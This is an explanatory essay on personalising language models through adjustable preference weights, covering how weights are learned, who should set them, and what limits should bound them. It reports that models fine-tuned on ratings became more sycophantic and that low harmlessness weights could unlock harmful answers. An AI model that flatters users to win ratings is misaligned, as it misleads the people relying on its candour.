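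PReF was not given a list of attributes. It learned its scoring functions, along with each user's weights, from many users' choices. This can reveal differences that no developer thought of, but it makes the weights hard to interpret. For example, weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on brevity give the same totals as weights of 0.5 on "helpfulness plus brevity" and 0.2 on "helpfulness minus brevity", so the choices can't show which pair of attributes is right. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for learned features in general and concludes that only the combined reward has a definite meaning.

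Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the functions they had already learned, and some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the attributes behind the data. *FaST* (2025) instead starts by automatically finding relevant features and describing each in words (for instance, how much humour or playfulness an explanation contains). A small language model scores answers on these features, and *FaST* then learns a user's reward model from a questionnaire. A user could inspect and correct weights on named features.

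### How many choices it takes

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) used a neural process, a network that converts each of a user's choices into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the average to predict further choices. On artificial data with two types of user, it was right 75.2% of the time when given no choices from the user, 88.2% when given three and 97.2% when given ten. This test was easier than predicting real people's choices, because real people don't fall into two types, and a single choice on which the two types disagree is enough to tell them apart.

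Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a harder test, with simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. This allows 8,192 kinds of user. Their model learned its own features from some users' choices, and they then fitted weights on those features for 500 new users. With ten choices from each new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance.

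Fitting weights to the features of an ordinary reward model didn't help either. Such a model learns from pooled ratings, so training doesn't push it to represent features that some people like and others dislike. Barreto and colleagues also show mathematically that collecting more ratings from the same raters can't remove all the error in predictions for new people. For a fixed number of ratings, it is better to have many raters who each give a few.

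Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first compared 15 pairs of answers, which PReF used to fit their weights. They then compared 15 more pairs, each containing an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version adjusted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adjusted answer 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the scoring functions came entirely from simulated users. However, the test didn't include answers adjusted to another volunteer's weights, so part of the gain could come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

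*LoRe*'s reported accuracy for new PRISM users is unreliable. The paper reported predicting 71% of their choices from about four choices each, compared with 61% for a single shared reward model. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they ran the code, accuracy was about 98%. After they fixed the formatting, it was about 59%, no better than the reward model that *LoRe* started from. They also cite private correspondence with the *LoRe* team indicating that the bug affected the published numbers.

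### Real people are harder to predict

Simulated users follow a formula, so fitting a similar formula to their choices works well. Lee, Kweon and colleagues tested a method called VRF on both simulated and real users in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). VRF estimates a range for each user's preferences instead of a single point, and the range is wide when the user has made few or inconsistent choices. The table shows how often VRF correctly predicted new users' choices.

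| Data | Users | One reward model for everyone | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | Simulated | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Real | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | Real | 60.2% | 61.6% |

VRF removes nearly half of the errors on PersonalLLM, but gains two points or less on the real users. It is more useful for judging how far to trust its predictions. On PRISM, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.7 points on average, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. A product could use VRF's confidence to decide when it has too little information about a user and should fall back on ordinary behaviour.

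Eldagla and colleagues tested whether individual weights help at all. They split each user's weights into a part common to everybody and a personal part, then measured accuracy with the personal part set to zero. On Community Alignment, a large dataset of people's choices between answers, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even users with over 250 comparisons gained nothing from the personal part. For new users, weights fitted to five choices were 1.2 points less accurate than the common weights alone.

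The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. With simulated users who had opposing tastes, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points. Planting artificial preferences in the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The researchers accept that real preferences may be weaker than these, or take a form the method can't detect.

PRISM may also obscure some of the differences between people. Its chatbots were instructed to answer in under 50 words, so people had little chance to show a preference for long or short answers. The case for weights is strongest for answer length.

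People's judgments are also inconsistent, which limits how well any method can predict them. In PRISM-X, people both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the one they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.57 means that, ignoring ties, they put about 79% of pairs in the same order both times. Judging whole conversations is a different task from choosing between two answers, but these results suggest comparing VRF's 62% with a ceiling of perhaps 80%, not 100%.

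PRISM-X tested how much a small gain in predicting people's preferences matters to those people. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on everybody's pooled ratings and another that also learned a code for each person, which mixed shared components in proportions specific to that person. Participants blindly compared first replies from four models: these two, an ordinary Llama, and a model with personal information in its prompt. They chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the ordinary one 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. After longer conversations, the individually tuned model's average rating was only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one's. Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people, and individual tuning added little.

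Better reward models may help, but size alone doesn't seem to. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model predicted personal preferences better than a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family in all three subject areas tested. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict people's ratings of personalised answers. The predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings, roughly the same as when GPT-5.4 acted as a judge. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately, which is a reason to ask the user directly.

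One way to find a person's weights is to ask about the prompt at hand. The system in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) writes several answers to a user's prompt, has the user compare some of them in pairs, and then selects one. This works even if the user's tastes vary by subject. But making several comparisons is too much effort for a routine request like a recipe, so the method suits occasional important requests, such as a difficult letter.

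### Describing oneself

A description takes only a few minutes to write and can include things that a short list of attributes leaves out. In PRISM-X, however, models with personal information in their prompts were less popular than models without it. Some prompts gave only facts such as age and employment, while others added a summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings. Kirk and colleagues attribute much of the drop in popularity to the prompted models' shorter replies, since people tended to choose longer ones.

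Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from descriptions, and better still from choices. Answers based on prompts that PRISM participants had written themselves beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers beat the unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time with five choices per user and 80.2% with ten. But language models playing the participants judged the answers, and such models predict individuals' preferences poorly. When GPT-4o played the PRISM-X participants and read the same conversations, it picked the person's favourite of the four models 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

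Longer descriptions create another problem, because most of what people say about themselves is irrelevant to a given question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 sets of values, drawn from answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences covering verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. A full profile had about 200 statements on values and four on style. Reward models and language models acting as judges used a profile to predict which of two answers the person would prefer.

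The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time when given the full profile, but over 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements. The second figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 had made no mistakes under those conditions. Even so, the gap shows that the models had trouble finding the few statements that mattered. When one answer fitted the person's values and the other fitted their preferred style, the models tended to choose the one that fitted the style. Newer models would probably do better, and a developer could also add a step that selects the relevant statements first.

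People may not have settled preferences to describe, because, as psychologists have found, they often form preferences only when a question makes them think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair et al., 2025) describes a dialogue built around this idea. A user first names a value, such as respectfulness, and says whether each of several varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour shows it, and why. A language model then guesses which features the user was relying on and suggests others to consider. The user can change their mind and go through the examples again. Once their view is stable, the program asks about the cases that are hardest for it to classify.

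In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples among its neighbours' orchards was being respectful. In another, nine people judged dilemmas facing a self-driving car. The dialogue improved accuracy by 9% to 12% compared with a version that didn't prompt reflection. The two studies had a small combined sample of 30 people, and neither task involved a chatbot's answers.

A language model reads the whole dialogue and uses it to judge new behaviour, without producing a preference vector. A similar dialogue could help people set weights by having them explain why they chose a blunt letter over a gentle one and then letting them revise the choice. But if reflection changes what people want, weights fitted to their quick choices will differ from those fitted to their considered ones, and more data won't show which set to use.

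### Learning from past conversations

Weights can be inferred from existing records, so the user doesn't have to do anything extra. Diaconescu (2026) did this with the PRISM dataset in a bachelor's thesis, *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*. Diaconescu used a classifier to score the replies each person had seen for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, then averaged the scores for each attribute, counting a reply more heavily the less the person had liked it. The four averages were rescaled to add up to 1 and used as weights for steering a Llama model.

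The formula can give an attribute a large weight because it is common in the replies, even if the person doesn't dislike it. If replies average 0.10 for toxicity and 0.02 for threats, a person who rated every reply the same would get a toxicity weight five times the threat weight, despite having expressed no view on either. In the experiment, steering favoured the reply the person had preferred in 59.9% of 197 cases, compared with 50% for chance. The advantage over steering everyone in the same direction was within sampling error.

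Most users never rate replies, so a company would have to rely on behaviour such as how much they write. PRISM-X suggests that behaviour is a poor substitute for ratings. People's ratings and the amounts they said they would pay identified the same favourite model 72.3% of the time. Their stated preferences matched behavioural signals, such as which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote, only about 30% to 39% of the time. People may write more because they like a model, or because they have to keep clarifying what they meant.

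Even deliberate choices can conflict with what people say they want. Both fine-tuned models in PRISM-X learned from people's ratings, and both became wordier and more sycophantic because people rated such answers higher. Among answers of the same length, a 1-point increase in sycophancy on a 10-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. A program that fitted weights to such choices could give flattery a positive weight because the user enjoyed it at the time, even if they would set that weight to zero when asked.

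On a scale from 0 to 100, PRISM-X participants gave methods that rely on their own ratings or stated preferences an average acceptability of 74.2, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. Whether inferring weights without consent respects the user is a separate question. A program could combine the two approaches by proposing weights based on past conversations and letting the user correct them before they take effect. This would work only with attributes the user can understand, such as those in *FaST*, and the user would need to see sample answers to judge what each correction does.

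## Whether developers, operators or users should set the weights

Someone else chooses which attributes appear on the screen, how far each slider moves and where it starts before a user corrects a proposed set of weights. Those choices can affect the answers more than the user's correction does, so deciding who should set the weights also means deciding who should make each of those choices.

### Four decisions behind one slider

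An online writing tutor for secondary schools might have a slider for candour, which runs from gentle feedback to blunt. In this example, one company (the developer) trained the language model, another (the operator) built the tutor on it, and the students are the users. The table lists the four decisions behind the slider and who seems to have the best claim to each.

| Decision | In the writing tutor | Best claim |
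|---|---|---|
| Which attributes exist | Candour has a weight and sarcasm doesn't | Developer, because every attribute needs scores and training |
| What range is open | Candour can go from 0.1 to 0.6 | Developer for the outer range, operator for a narrower one inside it |
| What the default is | New students start at 0.3 | Operator |
| What value applies in a conversation | A student preparing for an exam picks 0.5 | User |

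These decisions affect one another because the weights add up to 1. Suppose the tutor weights candour, warmth and brevity, and a student enters 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The limit of 0.6 on candour leaves 0.4 for the other two. If the tutor keeps them in proportion, each gets 0.2, twice what the student entered. Minimum weights can leave users with almost nothing to decide. If the developer requires at least 0.5 on harmlessness and the operator requires at least 0.4 on brevity, users control only the remaining 0.1.

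### Users know what they want, but few change a default

A student knows better than any developer whether blunt feedback makes her work harder or give up. She also bears most of the consequences, and many people would say she is entitled to choose badly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, puts users' freedom, as far as is safe and feasible, first among its general principles.

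Fixed weights also serve some people better than others. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that many language models lean towards the views of people who are white, male, American, liberal and wealthy. People who don't share those views lose more when they can't adjust the model, because they have to work around its leanings.

One objection to letting users set the weights is that they will choose flattery. The PRISM-X participants rated sycophantic answers higher, and a student could lower the weight on candour until the tutor praised everything. But users who enjoy praise can also use the weights to rule it out in advance.

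The risk of an echo chamber depends on the attribute. A weight on brevity can't create one, but a weight on loyalty or authority might, if it meant that a user heard only one side of every political dispute. People have always chosen their newspapers, but they know that others read the same articles and may criticise them, whereas nobody else sees a chatbot's private answer. A reasonable compromise is for the model to mention the main opposing view on contested questions whatever the weights are, which adds a sentence or two to the answer.

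The objection to user-set weights that seems hardest to answer is that most users won't set any. Employees who are automatically enrolled in a pension often keep the contribution rate their employer chose, though changing it takes a few minutes. Most people care less about a chatbot's sliders than about their pensions. If 5% of a million users moved a slider, whoever set the default weights would still have chosen them for the other 950,000, even though every user had the final say.

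### Operators know the purpose, and have something to sell

An operator is responsible for a product and knows its purpose. A tutor should leave some work to the student, while an assistant for busy lawyers should do as much as it can. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compared models' decisions with those of real institutions and found that a general-purpose model can't be relied on to guess such policies correctly.

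Researchers fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, to estimate how much weight the court gave to each feature of a case, such as a long delay or a problem with access to a lawyer. They then had ten language models decide the same cases and estimated each model's weights in the same way. They compared each model's weights with the court's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

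With no guidance, the models' similarity to the court's weights ranged from −0.211 to 0.844. The lowest and highest scores both came from versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (nano and mini), so an operator couldn't have predicted the result from the maker's name. Weller and Barkett then described the court's weights to the models in words, calling some features strong indicators and others weak ones. GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose by 0.906 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.682. Models that already matched the court well had little room to improve.

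This is good evidence for letting operators state a policy. It also shows how arbitrary the results can be when an operator accepts a default. In a second experiment, on German consumer credit, five models judged the same 600 applicants, half of whom were recorded as good risks. DeepSeek-v3.2 classified 5.5% of the applicants as good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini classified 68% that way.

The credit experiment also shows why an operator's authority needs limits. The bank's past decisions gave a weight of 0.16 to an applicant's sex and marital status and 0.13 to being a foreign worker, close to the 0.17 for length of employment. A model that followed this policy would discriminate. When Weller and Barkett described the policy to the models, similarity to the bank never rose above 0.21, partly because the models didn't adopt its weights on these protected attributes. But the models were close to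 guessing throughout, so the low similarity may partly reflect a general failure to apply the policy and not a useful safeguard.

Operators also have commercial reasons to choose weights that don't suit their users. The operator of a shopping assistant earns more when customers buy, so it might weight persuasion heavily and call the preset "friendly". A tutoring company that depends on renewals gains when students feel good about their essays, whether or not the essays improve. Competition corrects this only if customers notice, and flattery is hard for the person being flattered to notice. Publishing the default weights would help a little, because a journalist or a teacher could then ask why candour is set at only 0.1.

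### Developers can test the settings, but not decide what they are worth

The developer is best placed to find out what a setting does. It can test combinations of weights for accuracy and safety and discover, for instance, that a warmer model makes more medical mistakes. Few tutoring companies could afford this testing. The developer also supplies many operators, so a dangerous setting that it leaves open can appear in hundreds of products, and the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible.

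Dong and colleagues, who made SteerLM, promise control to end users in their abstract but are more cautious in their ethics statement. A model that produces violent or toxic text on request is useful for writing a video game villain or testing a safety system, but it is also useful to malicious people. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest that users who can't show an acceptable purpose should control only some attributes. They don't explain who would check these purposes, which would be a lot of work for a service with millions of users.

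They generally prefer "giving developers explicit control over model's value system" to dictating one that developers can't adjust. "Developers" here seems to include people who build products on a released model, which makes many of them operators. They compare this control with a fixed value system, not with one that users adjust, so the statement supports adjustable weights more than it supports keeping users from setting them.

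The main objection to letting developers set the weights is that their expertise covers only part of the question. They can test how much accuracy a model loses when it is made warmer, but the test can't settle whether a bereaved person should accept that loss. If developers decide, a few companies choose the trade-offs for hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to them. Developers also have products to sell and reputations to protect, and they can easily describe a restriction as a safety measure when it mainly avoids embarrassment. A partial check would be to require developers who block part of a weight's range to name the harm they expect from those settings.

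### People outside the conversation

The weights can affect people who had no say in them, such as someone who receives a scam email written by a model, or a tenant who gets an intimidating letter that a landlord drafted with an assistant. The user, operator and developer might all be content with the weights behind such messages, which is the best argument for a public or collective process, such as legislation or a citizens' assembly. Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of an attribute that we may not want a model to follow at all.

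But public approval doesn't make a setting right. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović makes this objection to voting on what self-driving cars should do when somebody must die. A narrow majority is an especially poor way to settle a moral dispute in a society whose members hold different values. For a chatbot used in a hundred countries, it also isn't clear whose majority should count. And if the public chose a complete preference vector, everyone would again get a single compromise that ignores their differences.

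These objections are much weaker if the public process sets only ranges, and only for attributes that affect outsiders, so that an assembly would not need to vote on brevity, for example. The car debate shows why outsiders can't rely on users to be considerate.

### The ethical knob

In 2017 the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that the state should impose one ethical setting on all self-driving cars. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explored letting passengers choose instead. They imagined a control with three positions for accidents in which the car can't save everyone. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save others, in egoistic mode it does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimises the number of deaths.

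They also described a continuous version, which is in effect a preference vector with two entries: x is the weight on the passenger's life and 1 − x is the weight on a third party's. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the course with the lower score. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and carrying on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and carrying on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the risk to the pedestrian were 70%, carrying on would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve, although it would if both lives had equal weight.

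Part of the argument for the knob is legal. A driver who stays on course to save her own life can often plead necessity, even if several pedestrians die, but a programmer who wrote the same choice into the car could not, because he was never in danger. The knob returns the decision to the person whose life is at stake, so in many cases she can use that defence. She might still have to pay compensation, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

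They also worry that if manufacturers fixed the setting, it would probably favour passengers, who buy the cars. If the law imposed impartiality, they worry that many people might refuse to use self-driving cars and so lose their much larger safety benefits.

Yet Contissa and colleagues would let each legal system limit how selfish a setting passengers can choose. With x at 0.95, for example, a car would carry on and certainly kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk, because 0.05 × 1 is less than 0.95 × 0.1. They also argue that a manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting should be liable along with the passenger.

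The passenger doesn't choose the formula behind the knob either. Suppose carrying on has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Adding up the risks gives 0.9 expected deaths for carrying on and 1.8 for swerving, so the car should carry on. Under a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, only the risk to the worst-off person in each case counts, so the car should swerve, since 0.6 is less than 0.9. Contissa and colleagues find the Rawlsian result counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be faces a 22.5% risk of death if the car carries on and 45% if it swerves. A weighted sum and the Tchebycheff rule can likewise rank a chatbot's answers differently.

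### Why considerate drivers might give up

Gogoll and Müller object to personal settings because everybody can end up less safe even when each driver acts sensibly. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on their article, gives their example. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone. The cars meet in a situation where everyone in one car must die.

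If both cars minimise harm, the person travelling alone always dies, which is one death. If both cars protect their own passengers, the result depends on which car is in a position to decide. If each is equally likely to be, then half the time the car with two people decides and one person dies, and half the time the other car decides and two people die, for an average of 1.5 deaths.

Now take one of the three, called Johanna. The table gives her chance of dying in such a situation under the same assumptions.

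| Johanna's setting | The others minimise harm | The others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protect herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna's setting makes no difference when she shares a car, because her car saves the two people in it under either rule. It matters only when she is alone and her car decides, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. In that case she dies if her car minimises harm and lives if it protects her. So whatever the others do, choosing the selfish setting lowers her probability of dying by 1/6.

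The others can reason in the same way, and if they all do, everyone's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish but all of them do worse when everyone is. Even if only Johanna switches, the risk to each of the other two rises by 1/6, so together they lose twice as much as she gains.

Gogoll and Müller conclude, in a passage that Bracanović quotes, that only state regulation can keep everyone on the considerate setting. They sum up the rule as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Without regulation, drivers who start out willing to sacrifice themselves would notice that selfish drivers were taking advantage of them and switch settings.

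Surveys suggest that many people have the preferences this argument depends on. In a study reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But Contissa and colleagues report that participants in the same research preferred to ride in cars that would protect them, and that most seemed to disapprove of a law imposing the impartial rule. Hypothetical purchases are weak evidence about real ones, but the pattern is what we would expect from the table.

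Bracanović rejects both positions. He argues that a selfish personal setting treats other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and that a mandatory setting takes a moral decision away from the people involved and still sacrifices some of them for others without their consent. He proposes giving cars no rule for choosing one life over another.

### How far chatbots resemble cars

Some uses of a chatbot have the same structure as Johanna's choice. Suppose two equally good applicants use an assistant to write cover letters, and each can weight persuasiveness above accuracy. Either can gain an advantage by exaggerating, so both have a reason to do it. If both do, neither gains anything, and the employer learns less about them. An applicant who would have preferred that both letters be honest can't ensure this by moving her own slider, but a limit on everyone's weights could,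 at least if the applicants had no unrestricted model to turn to.

AI companies have a commercial reason to favour the user over the person who receives the user's email, just as carmakers have one to favour the passenger over the pedestrian.

The comparison fails for most attributes, though. When a student chooses short feedback, no other student's feedback gets longer, so there is no dilemma for a mandatory setting to solve. Imposing a common length would make many people worse off without protecting anyone. A user who dislikes an answer can also ask again, whereas a passenger sets the knob before an accident and can't undo the result. The legal argument for the knob doesn't apply either, because someone drafting a misleading letter is rarely in mortal danger and can't plead necessity.

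Reward scores are also less trustworthy than the numbers in the car debate. Everyone in that debate agrees on what counts as a death, even if they dispute the probabilities. A chatbot's harmlessness score comes from a reward model, so a person who objects to a setting may disagree with how the model scores harmlessness rather than with the weight it is given.

Bracanović's third option, having no setting at all, isn't available for chatbots. A car can brake without a rule for ranking lives, but every chatbot answer has some length and some degree of candour, and training produces a default for these even if nobody sets the weights.

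It therefore makes sense to assign control of each attribute according to who could be harmed by a bad setting. Users can have nearly the whole range for brevity or difficulty, because a bad setting mainly harms them. Persuasiveness and harmlessness can affect outsiders, so someone other than the user needs to set the range. Many attributes fall in between, such as candour towards a student, which is mostly the student's business, though her teacher and parents may reasonably care too.

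### What AI companies' published rules do now

AI companies already divide authority among these parties, but through instructions rather than numerical weights. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the rules and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI uses "developers" for the companies that build on its models, called operators above. A "chain of command" determines which instruction applies when two conflict.

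OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, but operators or users can override defaults. This covers three of the four decisions. Hard rules set the range, defaults apply unless overridden, and instructions determine what happens in a given conversation. The fourth decision, which attributes exist, doesn't arise with written instructions.

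In the October revision, OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a subsection on using context, including past conversations and memories, to understand people's preferences. Using context could spare users from repeating themselves, but it also means that the model sometimes infers preferences they never stated. The PRISM-X participants found that kind of personalisation less acceptable than methods based on their own ratings or statements.

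OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the new text will help much with that. He finds the revision similar to the old version in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. Authority is hard to divide when an operator has a legitimate purpose that works against a particular user, such as when an AI tutor won't write an essay for a student who is about to fail.

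Anthropic described a similar arrangement in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it further as far as the operator allows. For example, an operator can restrict Claude to certain tasks, and a user can ask for harsh feedback. But operators can't turn Claude against the users it is serving. Claude should also tell users when it can't help with something, regardless of what the operator wants, so that they can look elsewhere. A simple ranking of the three parties would not give users these protections.

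Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above finishing a task. When *THE Journal* reported on the draft in September 2026, Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

Unlike linear weights, rankings like these can put one requirement strictly ahead of another. If the tutor's operator forbids writing essays for students, a student can't override that rule, however much she wants an essay. Ranked instructions suit such rules but are less useful for matters of degree. If the operator writes "be encouraging" and the student writes "be honest", their instructions don't settle how encouraging an honest comment should be, and the student can't see how much the operator lets her change. A company could combine the two methods by using instructions to set what is allowed and weights for the remaining choices.

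### A precedent in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 already gives people some control over recommender systems, the programs that decide which posts, videos or products a platform shows first. Many of these systems add up several predictions, such as how likely a user is to click on a post or share it, much as a preference vector combines attribute scores.

Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions. They must list the most significant criteria, give reasons for the relative importance of each, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the screen where the ranking appears. But the article doesn't oblige a platform to offer options or publish numerical weights, and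 the smallest companies are exempt.

Article 38 adds a requirement for the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

In terms of the four decisions, the law lets the platform choose the parameters and the default, requires the range to include one particular setting, and lets users choose among the available settings. Article 38 may have little effect on what most people see, because a platform can keep the profiled feed as its default and few people change defaults.

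Both articles concern the ranking of existing items, so they are a precedent for chatbots that write their own answers, but they would need adapting. An equivalent for chatbots might require operators to publish their default weights with reasons, put the controls beside the conversation, and offer a setting that uses nothing inferred about the user. Operators could meet the first requirement more easily with numerical weights than with a long system prompt. These rules would not protect the person who receives the scam email, because they cover only the relationship between a service and its users. The Act handles wider harms separately, in Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create for society.

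## What limits must bound the weights

Several researchers who build adjustable models also warn about them. Dong and colleagues left hate speech off SteerLM's list of attributes and suggested limiting some others to users with an acceptable purpose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward model behind directional preference alignment (DPA) fails to recognise harmful content, the language model trained on its scores could produce that content. Karouzos and Aletras note that a LambdaMix user can lower the weight on harmlessness, and they want developers to test the available settings for harmful answers before release and restrict them where needed. None of them explains how to choose the restrictions. A minimum weight on harmlessness, the most obvious restriction, protects people much less than it seems to.

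### Four kinds of limit

A developer can withhold an attribute, open only part of its range, require a minimum weight on it, or forbid some behaviour outright.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld attribute | Users have no control for hate speech | Other controls can still produce it |
| Bounded range | Candour runs from 0.1 to 0.6 | Some combinations inside the range may be harmful |
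| Minimum weight | Harmlessness always counts for at least 0.2 | Enough helpfulness outweighs any harm |
| Hard limit | No instructions for making a nerve agent, whatever the weights are | The model may fail to recognise a forbidden request |

SteerLM shows why withholding an attribute is weak protection. Dong and colleagues trained it on every released Open Assistant conversation, including the bad ones, and kept toxicity and violence among its attributes. Hateful answers in that data presumably have high toxicity scores, so a user who requests toxicity 9 is partly requesting answers like them. SteerLM's measured toxicity hardly rose with the requested score, but a model that followed requested scores more closely would be more dangerous. It would probably be safer to train with the hate speech scores and then fix the request at zero so users can't change it.

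A bounded range limits only the attributes it covers. DPA's range covers only helpfulness and verbosity, so it does not prevent harm. The range must also be enforced. DPA puts the weights in the prompt as text, so a user who controls the prompt can type any numbers. A company that mixes LambdaMix's adapters on its own computers can reject numbers outside the range.

### Why a minimum weight is not a minimum of safety

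Suppose a model can answer a risky question in two ways. The first answer scores 90 for helpfulness and 10 for safety, and the second scores 40 and 90. The developer requires a safety weight of at least 0.2, and a user picks exactly that. The totals are:

- first answer: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74
- second answer: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50

The unsafe answer wins easily, although the user has obeyed the rule. The safer answer wins only when the safety weight passes about 0.385. In general, the switch comes at

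safety weight = helpfulness lost ÷ (helpfulness lost + safety gained)

which here is 50 ÷ (50 + 80). Both quantities depend on the prompt, so the switching point does too.

*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a question about how morphine works in pain management with one about how to synthesise fentanyl at home. The table gives a fuller and a more cautious answer to each question, with invented scores for helpfulness and safety.

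| Question | Fuller answer | Cautious answer | Cautious answer wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| How morphine works | 90, 80 | 75, 100 | 0.43 |
| How to make fentanyl | 90, 20 | 10, 90 | 0.53 |

Any minimum safety weight high enough to block the fentanyl recipe also forces the vaguer morphine answer on everybody. A minimum of 0.4 lets users choose between the two morphine answers but allows the recipe, while a minimum of 0.5 allows the recipe and also forces the vaguer morphine answer. A rule that rejects every answer with a safety score below 50 blocks the recipe whatever the weights are and still lets users choose between the two morphine answers.

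Another problem is that real models don't follow weights exactly. For example, LambdaMix's answer about manipulation in marketing scored worse for harmlessness at equal weights than when harmlessness had no weight. On that prompt, a minimum harmlessness weight of 0.5 would have allowed the worse answer and ruled out the better one.

### Training a model to stay within a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm, where other methods give it a weight. Crowd workers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is rated more helpful and a refusal more harmless. Separating the two questions raised agreement among the workers to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety,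 from 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, R. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a cost model, C, which scores harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below 0. The labels are essential because a model trained only on comparisons has no fixed zero from which a developer could set a threshold.

Ideally, training would make answers as helpful as possible on average while keeping every single one harmless:

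maximise the average of R, subject to C ≤ 0 for every answer

A model can write endlessly many answers, and reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee something about all of them. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average cost instead:

maximise the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

where d is a margin that the developer chooses. This is a much weaker requirement. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 have an average cost of −0.8, which satisfies the limit when d is 0.5, even though the tenth answer might be terrible.

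To enforce the limit, training maximises R − λC while adjusting the multiplier λ. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the model is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for relatively more. At any given moment, the objective is an ordinary weighted sum. A λ of 4, for example, ranks answers in the same way as weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness. But in Safe RLHF the developer chooses the acceptable amount of harm and training adjusts the weight to meet that limit, whereas someone using a preference vector chooses the weight directly and accepts whatever amount of harm results.

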